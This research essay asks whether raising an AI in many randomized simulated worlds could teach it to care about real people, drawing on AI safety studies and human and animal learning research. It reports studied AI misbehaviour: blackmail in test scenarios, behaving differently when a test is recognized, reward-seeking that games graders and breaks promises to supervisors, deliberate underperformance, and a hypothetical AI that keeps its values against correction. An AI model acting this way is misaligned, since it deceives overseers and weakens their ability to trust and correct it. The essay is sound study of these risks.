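The evidence that recognition affects conduct is mixed. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put Claude Opus 4 in the fictional blackmail scenario and asked it to consider first whether the scenario was real. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. But this comparison groups the runs by the model's own conclusion, so some other difference in its reasoning might have produced both the conclusion and the behaviour.

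Anthropic's researchers intervened more directly in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal activity associated with recognizing artificial scenarios, and misbehaviour increased in some tests. This is better evidence of cause and effect, although suppressing activity can disturb other things a model is doing.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a result in the opposite direction. Models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model's beliefs about a test's purpose can help explain this. A model that believes it is being tested on whether it can finish a job might treat a warning as an obstacle to get past. Metagaming also did not make o3 reliably better behaved. In one scenario, the model answers a private survey about gaining more power and must then give a copy to a safety board. As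 training went on, o3 reasoned more about hidden checks, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

So an AI that recognizes the village as a test might behave better or worse there than among real people, and its record in the village would be a poor guide to how it treats them. Village records might still help compare AIs, since the models that scored better on OpenAI's test also tended to do better in real use.

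### Whether variety hides the simulation

The village AI could behave differently in the real world only if it could tell that it had left the simulation. It couldn't tell if the real world looked like one more variation, as Tobin and colleagues hoped, but variety hides only the features that vary. Any feature that the simulated worlds share and the real world lacks remains as reliable a sign as an accurate health bar.

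Suppose that 90% of days in the villages contain some moral emergency, because the designer wants to use computing time efficiently, and that only 1% of real days do. An AI that starts out thinking simulation and reality equally likely, and then has a quiet day, should put the probability that it is in a simulation at

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.99}\approx 9\%.$$

After a day with an emergency, the AI should put the probability that it is in a simulation at about 99%. Training it on ten thousand drawing styles would not change that estimate. To lower it, the designer would have to include many days without emergencies, which teach the AI very little about need.

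According to OpenAI, newer models are better at spotting synthetic data, inconsistent responses from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem placed to test a particular behaviour. Scenarios that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. Variations generated by one program will probably share its flaws, so training on more of them gives a model more practice at noticing those flaws.

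One response to test recognition is to build tests from real conversations. OpenAI removes identifying details from past conversations with users and has a new model continue them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares this with the older method of testing on deliberately challenging prompts. Among 13 categories of behaviour that changed by a factor of more than 1.5, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12, and the challenging prompts in 7. When the new model uses software tools, another model has to simulate the tools' responses, and mistakes in the simulation can still reveal that it is a test.

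This differs from the results with car detectors, where crude variety often did better than careful realism. A model that has read about AI evaluations might gain something by detecting that a scenario is synthetic, whereas detecting a synthetic image doesn't help a car detector.

The village AI would start with an advantage over language models, which have read about tests of AI. An AI raised in a closed world whose books never mention computers may never form the idea that its world is artificial. That would change once its makers connected it to the real world, because the transition would be hard to miss and the AI could then learn what the village had been. If the makers use only the recipe outside the simulation, the new AI grows up among real people and never goes through this transition. Test recognition then matters mainly because it could make the evidence that the recipe works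 unreliable.

None of these studies measured whether models trained on many kinds of scenario recognize tests better or worse than models trained on few. It is still an open question whether variety itself makes artificial scenarios harder or easier for models to recognize.

### A grader in every world

*Reward-seeking* means reasoning about what the grader or reward process will score highly, and acting to achieve it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example from a late version of o3. A user asked it for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4.

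An AI can earn a lot of reward without seeking it. The mouse that ran to the corner of its maze had presumably never represented reward. Reward-seeking also doesn't require cheating, because a reward-seeker does what the designer wants as long as the grader rewards what the designer intended.

That is why Højmark and colleagues doubt that the usual remedy for a proxy goal, adding situations that distinguish it from the intended goal, would work. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts how it will be graded scores well in those situations too. In the village example, adding puppets would teach an AI that used to head for round heads to feed the hungry instead. A reward-seeking AI would learn that this scoring program doesn't count puppets.

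Varied training might even favour reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains that a goal that applies in every context might be reinforced more often than one that is useful only in some. For example, "find out what this program counts" applies in every village, while "bring bread to the mill" applies in only a few. Redwood says it is far from certain that such goals will arise.

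### A toy model of diversity

*Physics of RL*, a blog post from early 2026, gives a mathematical version of this argument. It divides an AI's attempts at a task into those where the AI reasons about what will earn reward and acts on its conclusion, and those where it relies on task-specific skills without thinking about reward.

Let $p$ be the AI's *propensity* for reward-seeking, meaning the share of attempts that are of the first kind. Let $a$ be the average reward those attempts earn, and $b$ the average reward of the others. Overall, the AI earns an average of

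$$\bar R = p\,a+(1-p)\,b .$$

The difference $a-b$ is the *skill gap*. Training changes the AI in whatever direction increases $\bar R$. If we describe the propensity by its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, then the slope of $\bar R$ is

$$p(1-p)(a-b).$$

Reward-seeking therefore spreads if it brings higher reward, but only slowly while it is rare. Suppose the village AI thinks about the scoring program once in a thousand attempts, and scores 0.8 when it does and 0.5 when it doesn't. The slope is about 0.0003. If it thought about the program in half its attempts, the slope would be 0.075, or 250 times as steep.

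Both kinds of attempt improve with practice, at a speed the post calls *learnability*. $b$ rises because 999 of every thousand attempts use ordinary village skills. If it reaches $a$ before reward-seeking becomes common, the slope falls to zero and reward-seeking stays rare. Reward-seeking can also become common without an initial skill gap, if the AI improves at it fast enough to overtake its ordinary village skills.

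When an AI trains in more than one environment, what it learns in one affects what it does in the others, more so if they are similar. This effect is called *transfer*. Suppose that learning to think about the scoring program in one village has a tenth of its effect in every other village, while learning where that village keeps its bread has a hundredth. With 100 villages, the first kind of learning proceeds $1+99\times0.1=10.9$ times as fast as it would in a single village, while the second proceeds only 1.99 times as fast. This makes reward-seeking much more likely to develop before the local skills do.

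The *critical diversity* is the number of environments at which the outcome switches to reward-seeking. In the post's simulations, this number was higher when reward-seeking was rarer to begin with, and the boundary was roughly a straight line on log-log axes. This may be because the slope above is proportional to $p$ while $p$ is small, so a habit that starts out ten times rarer needs about ten times the push, which extra environments can supply. Even a very rare habit could therefore become dominant if training were varied enough.

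The post then allows environments to differ in their skills and in how similar they are to each other. The result still holds if reward-seeking improves performance on average and transfers at least as well as the direct skills.

These are large assumptions, and the author calls several of them unrealistic. Real reasoning doesn't divide neatly into two kinds. The model lets the AI reach perfect performance by either route, and it assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help when the AI approaches the same task by thinking about reward, though an AI that knows where the bread is will surely find it faster whatever its motive. According to a footnote in the post, allowing for this would make reward-seeking easier to reach. The model also adds up transfers from different environments as if they never interfered. The author recommends against taking the details too seriously and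 proposes experiments with small language models to find out which of these quantities matter.

The skill gap may be the most useful quantity to consider for the villages. If the scoring program rewards exactly what meets the villagers' needs, an AI gains little by thinking about the program rather than the villager. If the program also counts people fed against their will, an AI that notices this will earn more than one that respects refusals. The designer can reduce the mistakes in the reward that create this gap, but checking the reward in ten thousand different worlds is much harder than checking it in one.

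In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their *trait selection decomposition* describes, in measurable quantities, the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. The team tested the decomposition on several training pipelines. If it accurately describes how traits spread, the prediction about variety is more credible, but confirming that prediction would require a direct comparison of narrow and varied training.

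### What researchers have measured

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, measured how a trait can spread although nobody rewards it. They use the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which one step of training changes the probability of that response. The share of responses with the trait then changes by

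$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s).$$

If half of a model's answers are flattering, and a training step makes each of those 10% more likely and each of the others 10% less likely, the share of flattering answers rises by five percentage points. This calculation doesn't depend on why the flattering answers became more likely, which may be only that they were more often correct.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic questions with four answer options, rewarding only correct answers. Each question came with a hint, supposedly from another person. When the hints were right at least half the time in training, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. The equation closely predicted how fast this happened. The hint is analogous to a tear that usually indicates need, and the model learned to defer to it even though the reward was never wrong.

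The best measurement of reward-seeking itself comes from Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI. Asking a model whether it cares about its grader is unreliable, because a capable model may recognize the question as a test. One version of o3 reasoned that it should side with users because that was what graders would reward. The researchers therefore changed what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on synthetic articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain feature $f$ and that the company's leadership prefers its opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is

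$$\text{rate of } f \text{ in the first copy}-\text{rate of } f \text{ in the second copy}.$$

A model that ignores its grader should have a gap of zero or less. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, explains why two copies are necessary. If one copy starts writing code in the style that graders supposedly reward, the reason might only be that it has just read so much about that style.

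To check the method, they trained three models to please the user, the grader or the leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's gaps favoured the party it had learned to please. They also tested a model that Redwood had trained to cheat on its tests. The model's mean gap was 86 points, compared with 33 without that training.

They then applied the method to versions of o3 saved during capabilities training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader on harmless questions of programming style. Their responses to other authorities changed much less. In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and the task then turned out to be impossible without it.

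| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing graders reward finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time in the last column, and anyone who saw only that figure would think it fairly honest.

These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used. The figures also measure the effect of more training, not more *varied* training. To test the toy model's central claim, researchers would need to train one model on ten kinds of task and another on a thousand, for the same length of time.

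In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was one person's course project on one model, but it is a reason not to assume that every run of reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

Reward-seeking may also stay limited to situations like those in which the model learned it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, ones that encouraged cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks too. When an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, it refused, as the normal model did. But the researchers could get it to misbehave even on such requests by telling it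 that its work would be graded and putting a grader in plain view.

On an optimistic reading, a village AI would care about its score only in the village. But if every kind act in its life had been part of a graded task, it might then have nothing to guide it on the kerb, whereas Claude had other training to fall back on.

### What could change the outcome

Other skills besides reward-seeking are useful everywhere. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also generalizes across environments, and another replied that most of the abstract reasoning skills we want do too. Working out what another being needs should also generalize. If variety favours whatever works in every village, it favours this skill as well, and the toy model doesn't imply that reward-seeking will prevail. Another reader suggested accounting for how much work each skill takes. If an AI has to understand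 the villager's hunger anyway to earn the reward, then also thinking about the scoring program is extra work with little benefit.

When two motives earn the same reward, the AI's starting point may determine which one prevails. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows this for a simple learner. Each update to a motive is proportional to how much better than average it performs and to how often the learner acts on it. If two motives are equally successful, the one the learner acts on more often at the start grows faster, and its lead keeps increasing. Learners in which different motives prevail look identical in training and differ only in new situations.

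Geodesic also tried unequal rewards. In one example, honest effort succeeds 80% of the time and cheating always succeeds. A learner that starts out rarely cheating learns honest effort first, but with enough further training it learns to cheat. The learner's starting tendency can therefore decide what it learns when the rewards are equal, but it only delays cheating when cheating earns more. The model has a single task, so it doesn't test the effect of varied training.

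Safety training can also change the outcome, but not always for the better. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared o3 at a late stage of capabilities training with the version OpenAI released.

| Scenario | Metagaming, late in training | Metagaming, released model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Quiz where a high score blocks the model's release | 23.5% | 54.5% |

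In the first scenario, misbehaviour also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing its reasons down. In the third scenario, the model deliberately did badly in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7%. The order of training may also matter. A comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes Schoen and Nitishinskaya's observation that models began to reason more about reward again when given more capabilities training after their safety training, though the two had not studied this in depth.

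A reward-seeker might also behave quite well. *Physics of RL* suggests that, where there is no grader, it might consider what a good grader would reward. Redwood Research adds that developers would probably notice a simple reward-seeker, because they could offer it real control over its own reward in a sealed-off system and it would have little reason to refuse. But it might not believe the offer. And if developers then trained the AI until it stopped taking such offers, they might get one that is willing to give up reward now to keep its influence in the long run, which would be harder to detect.

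The starting point matters a great deal in Geodesic's model, and for a brain-like AI it would come from innate drives. A drive that rewards another being's recovery would have to become established early, before the AI could work out that its behavior was being scored.

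## Varied experience in human and animal learning

Children come to care about other people after growing up in a single world, with one kind of physics and a limited range of faces. A varied upbringing therefore can't be necessary for learning values, though it might help. Psychologists have studied the effects of varied experience for decades, mostly on how people learn concepts and skills and less often on how they treat each other. Justin Wood's laboratory has raised newborn chicks in virtual worlds, where they became attached to simulated objects.

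### Slower learning that generalizes better

In *How variability shapes learning and generalization*, Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022) reviewed more than 150 studies and found in many fields that varied examples usually make learning harder at first but eventually lead to more general and robust performance. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' summary of the review, *The role of variability* (2022), gives the example of an infant who has met only chihuahuas and struggles to learn what "dog" means.

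Variety may help by showing learners which features are irrelevant, as the designer of the ten thousand villages hopes. It may also simply include more of the odd cases that turn up later, or force learners to reconstruct what they know instead of repeating it. Studies use "variability" to mean at least four different things, including the number of examples and the schedule of practice, and nobody had compared the four directly.

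In a 1968 experiment, Posner and Keele taught people to classify patterns of dots, each a distorted copy of an original that the learners never saw. *The effects of information order and learning mode on schema abstraction* (Elio and Anderson, 1984) explains that people learned faster from patterns that varied little, but those who trained on more varied patterns did best on new ones. People also classified the unseen originals more easily than other new patterns from the same categories, according to the abstract that Psychology Software Tools reprints with its version of the experiment. They seem to have learned something about what the copies had in common.

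In *Learn locally, think globally* (2010), Perry, Samuelson and colleagues taught sixteen 18-month-olds the names of 12 object categories. Half of the children saw very similar examples of each category, and half saw varied ones. All the children learned the names of the examples they saw, but only those who saw varied examples extended the names to new objects. These children's vocabularies also began to grow faster outside the laboratory. Each group had only eight children, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

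Even irrelevant variety can help learning. *All the Right Noises* reports that toddlers learned words better when the objects' backgrounds varied, much as Tobin's network learned from random textures. It also describes an experiment in which adults solving gear puzzles discovered a shortcut sooner when the puzzles appeared at random places on the screen.

### When variety doesn't help

Only some kinds of irrelevant variation help learners generalize. When people practise judging the angle of a striped pattern, their improvement often disappears if the pattern moves to another part of their visual field. *Task-Irrelevant Phase but not Contrast Variability Unlocks Generalization in Visual Perceptual Learning* (2025) found that varying the position of the stripes within the pattern helped people generalize, while varying the contrast did not. Both features were irrelevant to the task, so a designer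 could not have known from irrelevance alone which one to vary.

*The effects of high versus low talker variability and individual aptitude* tested whether people learn Mandarin tones better from several speakers than from one. Hearing several speakers did not improve generalization. In all but one test, the results were at least three times as likely if variety made no difference as if it helped. Earlier studies had found a benefit for learning consonants and vowels, so the benefit may depend on what people are learning.

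Learners may also need some knowledge before they can benefit from varied examples. In *The Limits of Infants' Early Word Learning*, young infants failed to learn names when they saw several examples of each object, perhaps because they couldn't yet tell what the examples had in common. *NewAbstractConcepts* describes a similar result from Braithwaite and Goldstone, who found that varying the surface details of mathematics problems helped experts, while novices learned more from similar examples.

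This suggests starting with little variety and adding more. Elio and Anderson tested the idea by teaching 45 people to recognize the members of two imaginary clubs from descriptions of their jobs, hobbies and other traits. No single trait determined which club someone belonged to. One group saw a representative mixture of members throughout, while another began with the most common types and met the rarer ones later. By the end, everyone had studied the same people. The group that began with common types classified 91% of the members correctly, compared with 80% for the other group. This difference was not statistically significant, but the group that began with common types was significantly better at rating how typical each member was. The advantage seemed to reverse when the experimenters got people to analyse the descriptions more deliberately.

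OpenAI's automatic method for widening a simulator's parameter ranges also started narrow. But Brown and Young's maze agents kept valuing features of the first object they had learned to reach, so a narrow start could leave an AI with an early proxy goal. Elio and Anderson told their learners whether each answer was right, and the learners had no reason to repeat an early mistake. Their result is better evidence about learning a concept of need than about coming to care about need.

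Better performance after varied training also doesn't prove that someone learned an abstract rule. In *An instance-based model account of the benefits of varied practice* (Gorman and Goldstone, 2022), people practised launching a projectile from one position or several. Varied practice helped, but a model that compared each new throw with remembered ones could explain the benefit, provided that varied practice also made people generalize more broadly from each memory. An AI trained in ten thousand simulated villages might likewise do well in a new one by remembering similar villages, but this would help less on a real street that resembles none of them.

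### Noticing that an old lesson applies

Suppose a doctor has rays that can destroy a stomach tumour, but rays that strong would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once. *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) reports that about 10% of students find this solution unaided. About 30% find it after reading how a general captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. With a hint to use the story, about 75% find it. Many students had evidently learned what they needed from the story but hadn't noticed that it applied.

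In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) gave people two stories instead of one. The second might describe a fire chief who had a circle of people throw buckets of water at a blaze all at once. People wrote down what the stories had in common before they tried the doctor's problem. They solved it more often than people who had read only one such story, and those whose descriptions captured more of the shared solution did best.

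Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, repeated and extended this work in five experiments. The table combines results from four of them.

| Preparation | Gap before the doctor's problem | Solved without a hint | Solved in total, including after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stories, no comparison | None | 16% | 74% |
| Two stories, compared | None | 47% | 68% |
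| Two stories, compared | 30 minutes on an unrelated task | 11% | 71% |
| Two stories, compared | One week | 7% | 47% |
| Two stories, compared; problem reworded | One week | 23% | 62% |
| Three examples, guided comparison; problem reworded | One week | 74% | 91% |

Reading two stories without comparing them was no better than reading one, at least until people were told to use the stories. The benefit of comparing them disappeared when people spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire. Most could still use the stories when told to, so they hadn't forgotten them. Catrambone and Holyoak think the change of context was the main obstacle, rather than the passage of time.

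In the last row, the experimenters added a third example and asked detailed questions about the goals, obstacles and methods in the stories. Without guidance, students had often picked out irrelevant similarities, such as a hero who saves the day. The experimenters also changed the wording to emphasize that the rays must arrive together. The experiment had only 23 participants and changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

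Surface features also affect whether people notice an analogy. Holyoak and Koh asked students how to use lasers to mend the filament inside a sealed light bulb without breaking the glass. Of 21 students who had studied the doctor's problem in their psychology course several days earlier, 81% thought of using several weak lasers. Only one of ten other students did. Lasers resemble X-rays much more than armies do, which probably helped the first group remember the doctor's problem.

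An AI that leaves its simulation goes through a much larger change of context than a student who fills in a questionnaire. It might have a good abstract concept of need and still not recognize the man on the kerb as an example. Meeting hungry cartoons and injured stick insects may not be enough to prevent this. The designer could also have the AI explain what their situations have in common, but the experiments with students tested whether people found a solution, not whether they wanted to use it.

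### Contact and cooperation among people

Research on prejudice comes closer to testing whether concern spreads. When contact with one group improves someone's attitudes towards another, psychologists call this the *secondary transfer effect*. In 2009, Thomas Pettigrew found that Germans who had more contact with foreigners living in Germany also had more favourable attitudes towards homeless people and gay people.

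One problem with surveys like this is that tolerant people may seek out contact with many groups. Nicole Tausch and colleagues addressed part of this problem in 2010 with surveys in Cyprus, Northern Ireland and Texas. They still found the effect after accounting for people's contact with the second group and their tendency to give socially desirable answers. Randomly assigning people to have contact would give stronger evidence that contact caused the change.

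A 2020 experiment by Salma Mousa used random assignment, although it tested a more modest kind of transfer. Mousa assigned Iraqi Christians displaced by the Islamic State to football teams that were either all Christian or partly Muslim. Players with Muslim teammates were later more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship award, and to train with Muslims six months afterwards. But they were not much more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or attend a mixed social event. Their goodwill extended more to new people on the football field than to new settings, which fits what happened to the students' analogies when the context changed.

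In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand tested whether cooperation carries over between games. Some people played prisoner's dilemmas that usually lasted many rounds, which made cooperation worthwhile, while others played versions that usually ended too quickly for it to be. Everyone then played a series of one-off games, including one in which a player decides how much money to give away. People who had played the longer games were more generous, more trusting and more willing to punish selfishness.

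A recipient who can't give anything back is much like the stranger who can't repay the village AI. But the carry-over occurred mainly among people who relied on quick intuitions, which suggests a habit of cooperating more than a new concern for others. It also appeared soon after the first games, so it might not last. In a related experiment in 2017, Michael Stagnaro, Antonio Arechar and Rand found that people who had played under rules that enforced cooperation were also more generous afterwards but, unlike participants in the earlier experiment, no more willing to punish selfishness.

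These participants were all adults or near-adults who already cared about some people. A few weeks of football or an hour of games might change when they act on that concern, but an AI in its first village still has to acquire the concern itself.

### Chicks in virtual worlds

Researchers can raise chicks in a simulation as an experiment, which they can't do with children. Wood's laboratory hatches chicks in darkness and, using night-vision goggles, carries them to small white chambers with a screen at each end. The only objects a chick sees are on the screens. The chicks eat grain because a heap of grain, unlike an object, doesn't keep a fixed shape. Chicks *imprint* on an object they see in their first few days, which means they become attached to it and try to stay near it. The researchers can therefore test whether a chick recognizes its object by showing that object beside an unfamiliar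 one.

Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, describe an experiment with 35 chicks. Each chick spent a week in a small room where it saw a single object turning back and forth through 60 degrees. The chicks learned a kind of invariance from this. They recognized the object from 11 new ranges of viewpoints, even when its image differed more from those they had seen than an unfamiliar object's image did.

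The researchers also trained neural networks on 10,000 images from a virtual copy of the chamber, and the networks learned to recognize objects from new viewpoints too. Those that learned from the order in which images appeared succeeded and failed on much the same viewpoints as the chicks. As an object turns or a chick walks around, one view changes smoothly into the next, which is a good clue that both show the same thing. A learner moving through one world can get some of the variety that a designer would otherwise create by randomization.

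An agent can still learn to stay near an object without learning to recognize it reliably. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) put reinforcement-learning agents with built-in curiosity in virtual copies of the chambers. The agents developed preferences that resembled imprinting, but they tended to recognize objects only from familiar viewpoints, while almost all the chicks recognized them from new ones. An upbringing that works for an animal may therefore produce a narrower attachment in an AI.

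Removing surface details can also prevent learning. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* (Wood and Wood, 2024) compared 11 chicks raised with a realistic object and 12 raised with a line drawing of one. The first group scored an average of 2.94 standard deviations above chance. The second group averaged 0.44, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance, although these chicks had seen their drawing for more than 100 hours. Four of the twelve individually scored above chance.

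The chicks apparently needed colour, texture and shading to learn about shape, though a designer might consider these nuisance features because an adult can easily recognize an object in a line drawing. In earlier experiments, chicks also failed to develop normal object recognition if objects moved too quickly or jerkily. Changing a villager's appearance from one moment to the next might cause similar trouble, whereas changing it between villages would leave each villager stable enough to learn about. However, the test measures which object a chick prefers to be near, so a low score could also mean that the drawing never triggered a strong attachment.

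Some innate expectations persist even when experience contradicts them. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), chicks grew up in a virtual world where objects that went out of sight reappeared somewhere else. The chicks still searched as if hidden objects stayed where they were. A designer might be able to protect something important in the same way, by building it in, but whether someone has consented is a much more complex matter than where an object is hidden.

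### Crude cues and learned concepts

Imprinting shows that an innate drive whose target must be learned is both useful and dangerous. A chick's drive to stay near its mother normally attaches to a hen, but in Wood's chambers it attaches to a shape on a screen. The chick can recognize the shape very well even though it has become attached to the wrong object.

Innate cues have to be simple. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes explains that people seem to have an innate face detector in the superior colliculus, a small part of the brainstem. It detects three dark blobs in a rough triangle, which is what a face looks like at low resolution. Similarly, a mouse's detector for attacking birds responds to a dark blob that expands in the upper part of the mouse's view. The superior colliculus is too small and low-resolution for anything much better, and a genome of about 25,000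 genes has little room to specify a proper face or tree detector.

Even a detector this crude could be enough for Cannell's correlation-guided proxy matching, which uses an innate circuit to find the learned one that should carry a drive. The detector's firing only has to match that of the brain's learned face circuits closely enough to distinguish them from other learned circuits. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell suggests that empathy begins this way, with innate circuits that respond to facial expressions, pupil size, blinking and tone of voice.

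Byrnes thinks this is broadly right but expects the details to be harder. He guesses that human social instincts involve about 30 separate innate reactions, and that Cannell has closer to five in mind. Cannell replied that reverse-engineering and testing these instincts would be a large part of the research.

Cannell also says that the connection has to form during a critical period, and that it depends on the learner's experiences staying fairly close to those its species evolved to learn from. When they don't, the learner imprints on the wrong object. This is a serious problem for domain randomization, which deliberately exposes a learner to unusual experiences.

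### What randomization could do to the drive

No one seems to have tested proxy matching in randomized worlds, so the rest of this argument is inference. Suppose that half of the beings an AI meets are in need, regardless of their appearance. The AI has an innate circuit that responds to a crying face with three dark blobs. Among beings with three-blob faces, the circuit fires for 90% of those in need and 10% of the others. It never fires for beings with other kinds of face, such as stick insects.

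If $D$ means that the circuit fires and $K$ means that a learned concept applies, their correlation is

$$r=\frac{P(D\text{ and }K)-P(D)\,P(K)}{\sqrt{P(D)\,(1-P(D))\;P(K)\,(1-P(K))}} .$$

The table shows how well three learned concepts match the circuit as faces become more varied.

| Share of beings with a three-blob face | "In need" | "Has a three-blob face" | "In need, with a three-blob face" |
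|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | None, since everyone has one | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 0% | Circuit never fires | Circuit never fires | Circuit never fires |

In the first row, "in need" and "in need, with a three-blob face" apply to exactly the same beings, so the drive attaches to a concept that doesn't yet distinguish the two. In the middle rows, the AI learns from randomization that stick insects have needs too, but the drive fits the narrower concept much better. The AI might understand that a stick insect is starving but want to help only beings with familiar faces. In the last row, the AI could learn an excellent concept of need, but the cue never fires, so the drive never attaches to anything.

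Thus the same randomization can make the concept less dependent on one kind of appearance while making the drive more dependent on that appearance. Tests of whether the AI recognizes need would not reveal this, because recognition would have improved.

The calculation leaves out an even better match, a learned concept of the crying face itself, which would correlate almost perfectly with the circuit whenever the circuit fired. Something other than correlation has to favour the concept of need, and it might be prediction. An AI that sees a villager fall into a ditch can expect crying before it sees the villager's face. Since Byrnes's Thought Assessors learn to predict innate signals, they could come to rely on the concept of need to predict the circuit's signal earlier.

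A designer could also keep the cue while varying everything else. Every being, including the stick insects, could have three dark blobs on its face and show distress in a way that the circuit detects. The circuit would then detect need equally well in every kind of body. But the three blobs would become a universal feature of the simulation, like the health bar, and a real animal or a person lying face down might not show them.

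Several unrelated cues might work better. Distress could trigger a face detector in some worlds, a voice detector in others and a movement detector in others still, with all three connected to the same drive. Need would then predict the drive in every world, while no single appearance would. Byrnes's guess of 30 innate reactions would be encouraging, because more kinds of cue would leave more room to vary any one of them.

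In a simulation, the designer could skip crude cues and activate the drive directly from the program's record of who is in need. The drive would then match need perfectly, whatever the villagers looked like, provided the record was right about cases such as a hungry villager who refuses food. But the record would not exist outside the simulation, so the learned concept would have to sustain the drive by itself in an AI that was still learning.

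The remaining option is to start the AI in a few worlds where the cue is reliable, and introduce stranger beings only after its drive to help has attached to something. This resembles the order that helped Elio and Anderson's learners, and fits Cannell's critical period. The risk comes when the AI first learns to distinguish need in general from need in someone with a familiar face, because the drive could attach to either concept. Researchers could test this by giving agents like Pak's a three-blob detector and a drive to help, varying the age at which the agents start to see a wider range of faces, and then checking whether they help a being that has never triggered the detector.

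## Arguments about where values differ from skills

OpenAI's robot hand learned in simulation to turn a real block, but there are several reasons to doubt that an AI could learn to care about real people in the same way. Some are objections to varying the simulated worlds, some to using simulation at all, and some to relying on any values an AI has learned from experience.

One can usually tell whether an objection is to randomization, to simulation or to neither by imagining that the AI grows up in a single simulated village, and then in a real one. If the objection no longer applies in the simulated village, it is an objection to randomization. If it applies there but not in the real village, it is an objection to simulation. If it applies in both villages, it is an objection to neither.

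Byrnes and Cannell have argued about several of these points, but both favour *testing* AIs in simulation. In an exchange about *the shard theory alignment scheme*, a proposal for instilling chosen values in language models, Cannell imagined a planet so crowded that people could test nuclear weapons only on inhabited cities or in a computer. Byrnes strongly supported sandbox tests but doubted that they would be enough, because the same design might grow into a well-behaved AI in the sandbox and a dangerous one outside it. Cannell replied that ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, wasn't enough to produce a good image classifier either, and that researchers still had to find a design that worked. They dispute whether growing up among simulated beings could produce concern for real ones, or reveal that a design produces it.

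### Correcting a grasp and correcting a value

Suppose the village AI leaves its simulation with two faults. It believes bread bakes in ten minutes, because the simulated ovens were fast, and it wants people to be grateful to it when it should want them to be fed. The first loaf it bakes in a real kitchen comes out raw. The AI wanted bread, so it looks for the mistake and bakes the next loaf longer. Nobody has to reward it for being right about ovens, because a false belief about ovens interferes with whatever it wants to do with bread.

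The desire for gratitude doesn't get in the way of anything the AI wants. The AI may even notice that its designer would have preferred it to care about hunger. But it will judge any change in its values by the values it already has. If $U_G$ measures how much gratitude it receives, it will usually find that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_G\mid\text{keep wanting gratitude}\right]>\mathbb{E}\left[U_G\mid\text{start wanting people fed}\right],$$

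because a future self that doesn't seek gratitude will probably get less of it. Experience can teach the AI how to get gratitude, but no experiment will come out wrong because gratitude was the wrong thing to want. Its other abilities also stay intact. A robot hand with the wrong idea of friction drops the block, while an AI with the wrong values may just get better at pursuing them, for instance by hiding the bread and then finding it for everyone.

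People treat their own evolved traits in much this way. Someone whose heart races before an exam sees the panic as a fault and tries to work around it, although a similar reaction helped their ancestors escape predators. But few people see contraception as a fault, even though it prevents the reproduction that sexual desire evolved to promote.

Training has the same asymmetry. Suppose a bug makes the rivers in some villages flow uphill. An AI raised there will still learn to plan, remember and experiment, because these skills help in almost any world. If a bug doubles the reward whenever a villager says thank you, the AI will still learn plenty of skills, but it may learn the wrong value. Training can tolerate many mistakes in the world but far fewer in the reward, which has to be correct even in unusual cases. Ten thousand villages will contain more mistakes of both kinds than one village.

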